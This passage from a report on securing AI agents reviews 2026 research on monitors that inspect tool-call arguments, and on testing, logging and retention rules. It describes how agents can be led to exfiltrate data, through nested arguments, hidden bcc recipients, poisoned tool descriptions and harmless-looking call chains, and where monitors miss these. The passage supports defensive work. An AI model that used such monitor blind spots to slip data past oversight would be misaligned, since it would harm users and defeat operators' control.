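A rule that names arguments is practical only if software can check them quickly. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source program that does this for 14 agent frameworks. Aegis attaches to the software an agent uses to contact its model. When the model replies with a tool call, Aegis pauses the agent and collects every piece of text in the arguments, including text inside lists and records nested up to 32 levels deep. If a call is nested more deeply, or contains more than 10,000 pieces of text, Aegis treats it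 as suspicious.

Aegis then compares the text with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as references to files that hold passwords. The contents of the arguments count for more than the tool's name, so a harmless name isn't enough to let a dangerous call pass. Finally, Aegis applies the company's policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The reviewer gets the full arguments and the signs of risk, and the agent can do nothing else until the reviewer decides.

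Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis's search for deeply nested text by placing attacks 9, 20 and 50 levels down. Aegis found the text at levels 9 and 20, and flagged the attack at level 50 because it couldn't reach the deepest level. A monitor that read only the top level of the arguments would have missed all three.

Across the whole test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries that contained an ordinary "or". Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to reply.

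Yuan and colleagues assembled the 48 attacks themselves from known techniques, and only two were data exfiltration attacks. The result shows that Aegis can find familiar patterns anywhere in the arguments. It is little evidence of how Aegis handles attacks that match no pattern, which they acknowledge it may miss.

The stranger's address in `bcc` is one of the harder cases. Aegis has a pattern for personal data that includes email addresses, but it would match Tom's address just as well. To tell the two apart, the farm would have to write a policy with an allow-list of recipients. Aegis also bases its checks on the tool's name and arguments, so it wouldn't catch a poisoned tool description or a change of access token. And it can't check calls that bypass the software it attaches to, so it meets Anderson's second condition only if the agent has no other way to act.

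### Vetting tools and combinations of calls

Checking a call's arguments is reliable only if the tool does what the call suggests. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) examines tools that do something else. The system vets each tool before an agent may use it, and later checks individual calls against the current task. It lists facts about each tool, such as "contacts the network", and applies written rules to them. One sample rule rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and contact the network. The rules are in a logic language called Answer Set Programming, so the same facts always produce the same decision and an auditor can see which rule applied.

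Ravindran and Deochake tested the vetting on 16 tools. Eight were harmless, and eight were harmful versions of real open-source tools. They added one kind of evidence at a time:

| Evidence about the tool | Harmful tools rejected, of 8 | Harmless tools rejected, of 8 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its description and documentation | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Also its requests to the operating system | 5 | 0 | 81% |
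| Also its effects in a test environment | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| Also its source code | 7 | 2 | 81% |

Descriptions alone were no better than chance for identifying harmful tools, because those tools had kept the descriptions of the originals. A rule requiring tool descriptions to be recorded would help an investigator find an instruction planted in a description, but the record wouldn't reveal that a tool with an honest-looking description secretly copies files.

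ToolGuardian was less convenient than the 88% figure suggests, because Ravindran and Deochake counted tools admitted with restrictions as admitted. With the evidence that gave the best result, ToolGuardian restricted all eight harmless tools. The sample is also so small that a single tool changes the result by six percentage points.

At the second stage, ToolGuardian made the right decision in all 20 test scenarios, but Ravindran and Deochake had designed the scenarios alongside the rules. They learned more by testing a simpler version that used ordinary program code instead of logic rules. When its rules about combinations of calls were removed, this version still judged all 12 single calls correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step workflows. In one such workflow, an agent reads customer records with a database tool and then updates a project page on GitHub. Each call is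 acceptable alone, but together they may put the records on the page. A monitor that examined every field of every call, one call at a time, could approve both.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, would define the requirement by results instead of fields. They want four properties to hold together:

- Every action traces back to an instruction from the user.
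- Sensitive data in a tool call's arguments goes only where its origin permits.
- Irrelevant text in a document doesn't sway the agent's decisions.
- Each tool does only what it declares.

Qu and colleagues compared the designs of 11 defences with this list, without running tests, and found that none covered all four properties. They credit CaMeL, the design behind the planner and reader split, with fully securing the first two, but it assumes that the tools are honest. The second property would apply to Maria's `bcc` field whatever a vendor called it, so this requirement is harder to evade than a list of field names. It is also harder to check, because the company has to know where each piece of data came from.

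### Measuring what a benchmark leaves out

A company that wants evidence of coverage may point to a benchmark, but a benchmark can have gaps of its own. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, built SafeAudit to estimate them. (This is a different team from the one behind TraceSafe.) SafeAudit treats a benchmark as a source of safety rules, and looks for unsafe behaviour that those rules fail to prevent:

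1. A model reads each unsafe case in the benchmark and writes a rule that would have prevented it, in the form "the agent must" or "must not".
2. A program picks a small set of rules that together deal with all the benchmark's unsafe cases, and a person removes duplicates.
3. Another model lists realistic sequences of tool calls, works out how each could go wrong, and turns them into new test cases with the same tools.
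4. The researchers run an agent on the new cases and add the rules to its instructions one at a time. After each rule, they drop the cases that a judge model now considers safe.
5. The cases that are still unsafe after the last rule count as uncovered.

The measure is then a simple fraction:

uncovered rate = cases still unsafe after all the rules / all new cases

If 500 new cases leave 100 unsafe ones, the uncovered rate is 20%.

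Chen and colleagues summarise their result as a rate of more than 20% across three benchmarks and 12 environments, such as email or travel booking. In the main tests, which used three models as the agent, the rate averaged about 31% and ranged from 5.6% to 78%. But it was below 20% in every result for one of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, and in every result from a separate test with GPT-5 as the agent on five environments.

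Chen and colleagues attribute the GPT-5 results partly to the model's ability to apply the benchmark's rules to new situations. A low uncovered rate can therefore mean either that the benchmark is thorough or that the agent is good at extending its rules. The rate also depends on the judge. In the email environment, it was 56% with the main judge and 46% with another.

SafeAudit audits benchmarks for agents, not monitors. The rules go into the agent's own instructions, and Chen and colleagues did not test monitors that block calls from outside the agent, which they leave to future work. An uncovered rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean a monitor would miss 20% of harmful actions.

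Some of the gaps it finds are still in peripheral fields. In one case, a user asked an agent to answer an email about an invoice and use the payment link from that email. The agent answered the right email but used a link from a different conversation, and that link might have been malicious. Chen and colleagues note that a filter on the agent's language can't catch a bad choice of parameter. Someone auditing a benchmark for monitors could start by counting how many cases have their decisive evidence in each field. If no case has it in a header, the benchmark can't support claims about how well monitors cover headers.

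### A test for each field

A company can also test its own monitor, using harmless markers instead of real secrets. The farm could make up a customer number that belongs to nobody and tell the monitor to flag it. It would then take a varied set of ordinary past actions, put the number in one field at a time, and run them with a test mailbox as the destination. The actions should pass through the same software as real ones, so that the test also covers the logging and the choice of fields.

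The farm would count misses separately for each field. For each miss, it would look for the marker in the log and then in the monitor's input to find where the marker was lost. Running the monitor on copies without the marker would give the false-positive rate. Long fields need a second version with the marker at the end, where software may cut it off.

Suppose the monitor misses none of the markers in `bcc`. How much that proves depends on the number of trials. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

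(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a monitor catches every marker in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 1%. A monitor with a higher miss rate would be unlikely to get a perfect score. With no misses in 30 trials, the bound is 9.5%, so a short demonstration is weak evidence. A single miss in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

These figures hold for one field. If the farm tests nine fields and wants 95% confidence in all nine bounds at once, 300 perfect trials per field support a bound of about 1.7% for each. The trials also have to differ. If the monitor always gives the same answer to the same email, sending that email 300 times amounts to one trial.

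Most importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of marker tested. An invented customer number is easy to recognise, so a perfect score shows mainly that the field reaches the monitor and that the monitor reads it. In TraceSafe, the guards that flagged every access key in an argument still missed most of the invented values. To test the monitor's judgment, the farm would need markers that look ordinary and are wrong only in context, such as a second test address that Maria never mentioned. Even then, the bound would describe an average over the farm's own examples, while an attacker would look for cases the monitor misses.

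### Private data in fuller logs

The arguments of a tool call that sends an email can contain customers' names, prices and the whole text of the message. A log that keeps all of them becomes a target for attackers and lets more employees read other people's correspondence. Logging access tokens is riskier still, because anyone who copies one from the log may be able to use it.

This drawback comes more from storing the fields than from checking them. A monitor that acts before a call runs can read the full record and keep only its verdict, but if it misses something, an investigator has nothing to examine. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that a reliable record of a breach could replace stronger prevention, because a clever intruder can erase the traces. Aegis links its log entries so that a later change to any of them is detectable. This protects the evidence, but it can't undo an action the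 agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

A log can store less by using an old technique for protecting passwords. Saltzer and Schroeder describe systems that ran each password through a hard-to-reverse calculation and stored only the result. The modern version is a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same value. If the log contained a hash of each recipient's address, a reviewer could tell that the address in `bcc` matched no earlier recipient without learning whose it was.

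Hashing works best for access tokens, which are too long and random to guess. Email addresses are easier to guess, so anyone with the log could hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches, unless the company computes the hashes with a secret key stored elsewhere. Hashing also removes details that might have raised suspicion. An address that differs from Tom's by one character has a completely different hash, so a reviewer couldn't notice the resemblance. A hashed URL no longer shows that it contained sales figures.

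Deleting logs early is simpler, but the law may limit it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, sets the same minimum for companies that provide the systems. Under the CEN draft, where harm is irreversible, logs must also last long enough for someone to identify and attribute it.

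A company doesn't have to treat all fields alike. It could keep recipients, website names and hashed tokens for a year, delete message bodies and attachments after a month if the law allows, and let only a few investigators read any of it. The ISO/IEC draft leaves room for this. According to VDE, it prescribes no fixed layout, expects rules on who may read or delete logs, and reserves long-term storage for logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes.

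### Storage, delay and false alarms

Elastic's log of 13 million events would take up 6.5 gigabytes if each entry included 500 bytes of addresses, filenames and URLs, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. If each event also included a two-megabyte attachment, the log would take up about 26 terabytes. A rule that required "full content" would therefore need about 4,000 times as much storage as one that covered only the short fields.

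Delay depends on what does the checking. Aegis takes 8 milliseconds, which would be hard to notice. A second language model takes longer and costs money for every call. When Ravindran and Deochake used a model to apply their rules, it read about 2,750 tokens and wrote about 590 for each decision. A person is slower still, and Aegis waits up to five minutes for a person to respond. These differences favour checking every call with a program and sending only the doubtful ones to a model or a person.

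False alarms are harder to avoid because they add up across fields. Suppose a company runs ten checks, one per field, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls. If the errors are independent, about 9.6% of harmless calls (1 − 0.99¹⁰) will get at least one flag. That would use up almost the whole false-positive budget that Pramod and colleagues allowed.

The company can reduce this number by letting only some checks block a call. The monitor might block an email to a recipient outside the allow-list but only log an unusual filename. The company can also make narrow exceptions. Yuan and colleagues suggest exempting the database tools that caused their six false alarms and keeping the rule for everything else. An attack might get through any exception, so the company would have to repeat the marker test after adding one.

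A monitoring system can also cover more fields without having one model read them all. Anthropic had reasons to limit its classifier's input, and a separate program can check the fields left out. A sensible coverage rule would therefore apply to the monitoring system as a whole.

### Fields that nobody expected

A tool update can add fields that the monitor has no rule for. Suppose the maker of Maria's email tool adds an argument called `forward_to`. If the monitor ignores arguments it doesn't recognise, the update creates a blind spot that nobody has any reason to notice. Blocking them would make some of Maria's emails fail, but people would learn of the missing rule when she complained that morning.

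Saltzer and Schroeder preferred systems that fail by refusing access. Their principle of fail-safe defaults denies access unless it is explicitly permitted. A mistake in such a system usually causes a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of forbidden things can allow access unnoticed for a long time.

If a monitor blocks too much, people may turn it off, as some developers did with permission prompts. Saltzer and Schroeder also recognised this risk, and wanted protection to be easy enough that people would use it routinely. A compromise is to block unknown arguments only in tools that send data out or do something irreversible, and to raise an alert for unknown arguments in other tools. Tool makers could help by announcing new arguments early enough for companies to write a rule and run the marker test before the update arrives.

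This approach works for named arguments but not for fields that can hold anything. A shell command is a single, familiar argument, so a monitor that blocks only unknown names will accept it whatever it contains. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's parser would help with simple commands. For more complicated ones, the company has to restrict what the command can reach, or try it out first, as Caper does. Blocking every unfamiliar transport header would stop legitimate traffic, because ordinary software adds new headers all the time. It makes more sense to require a check on the few headers that change what a request does, starting with the access token.
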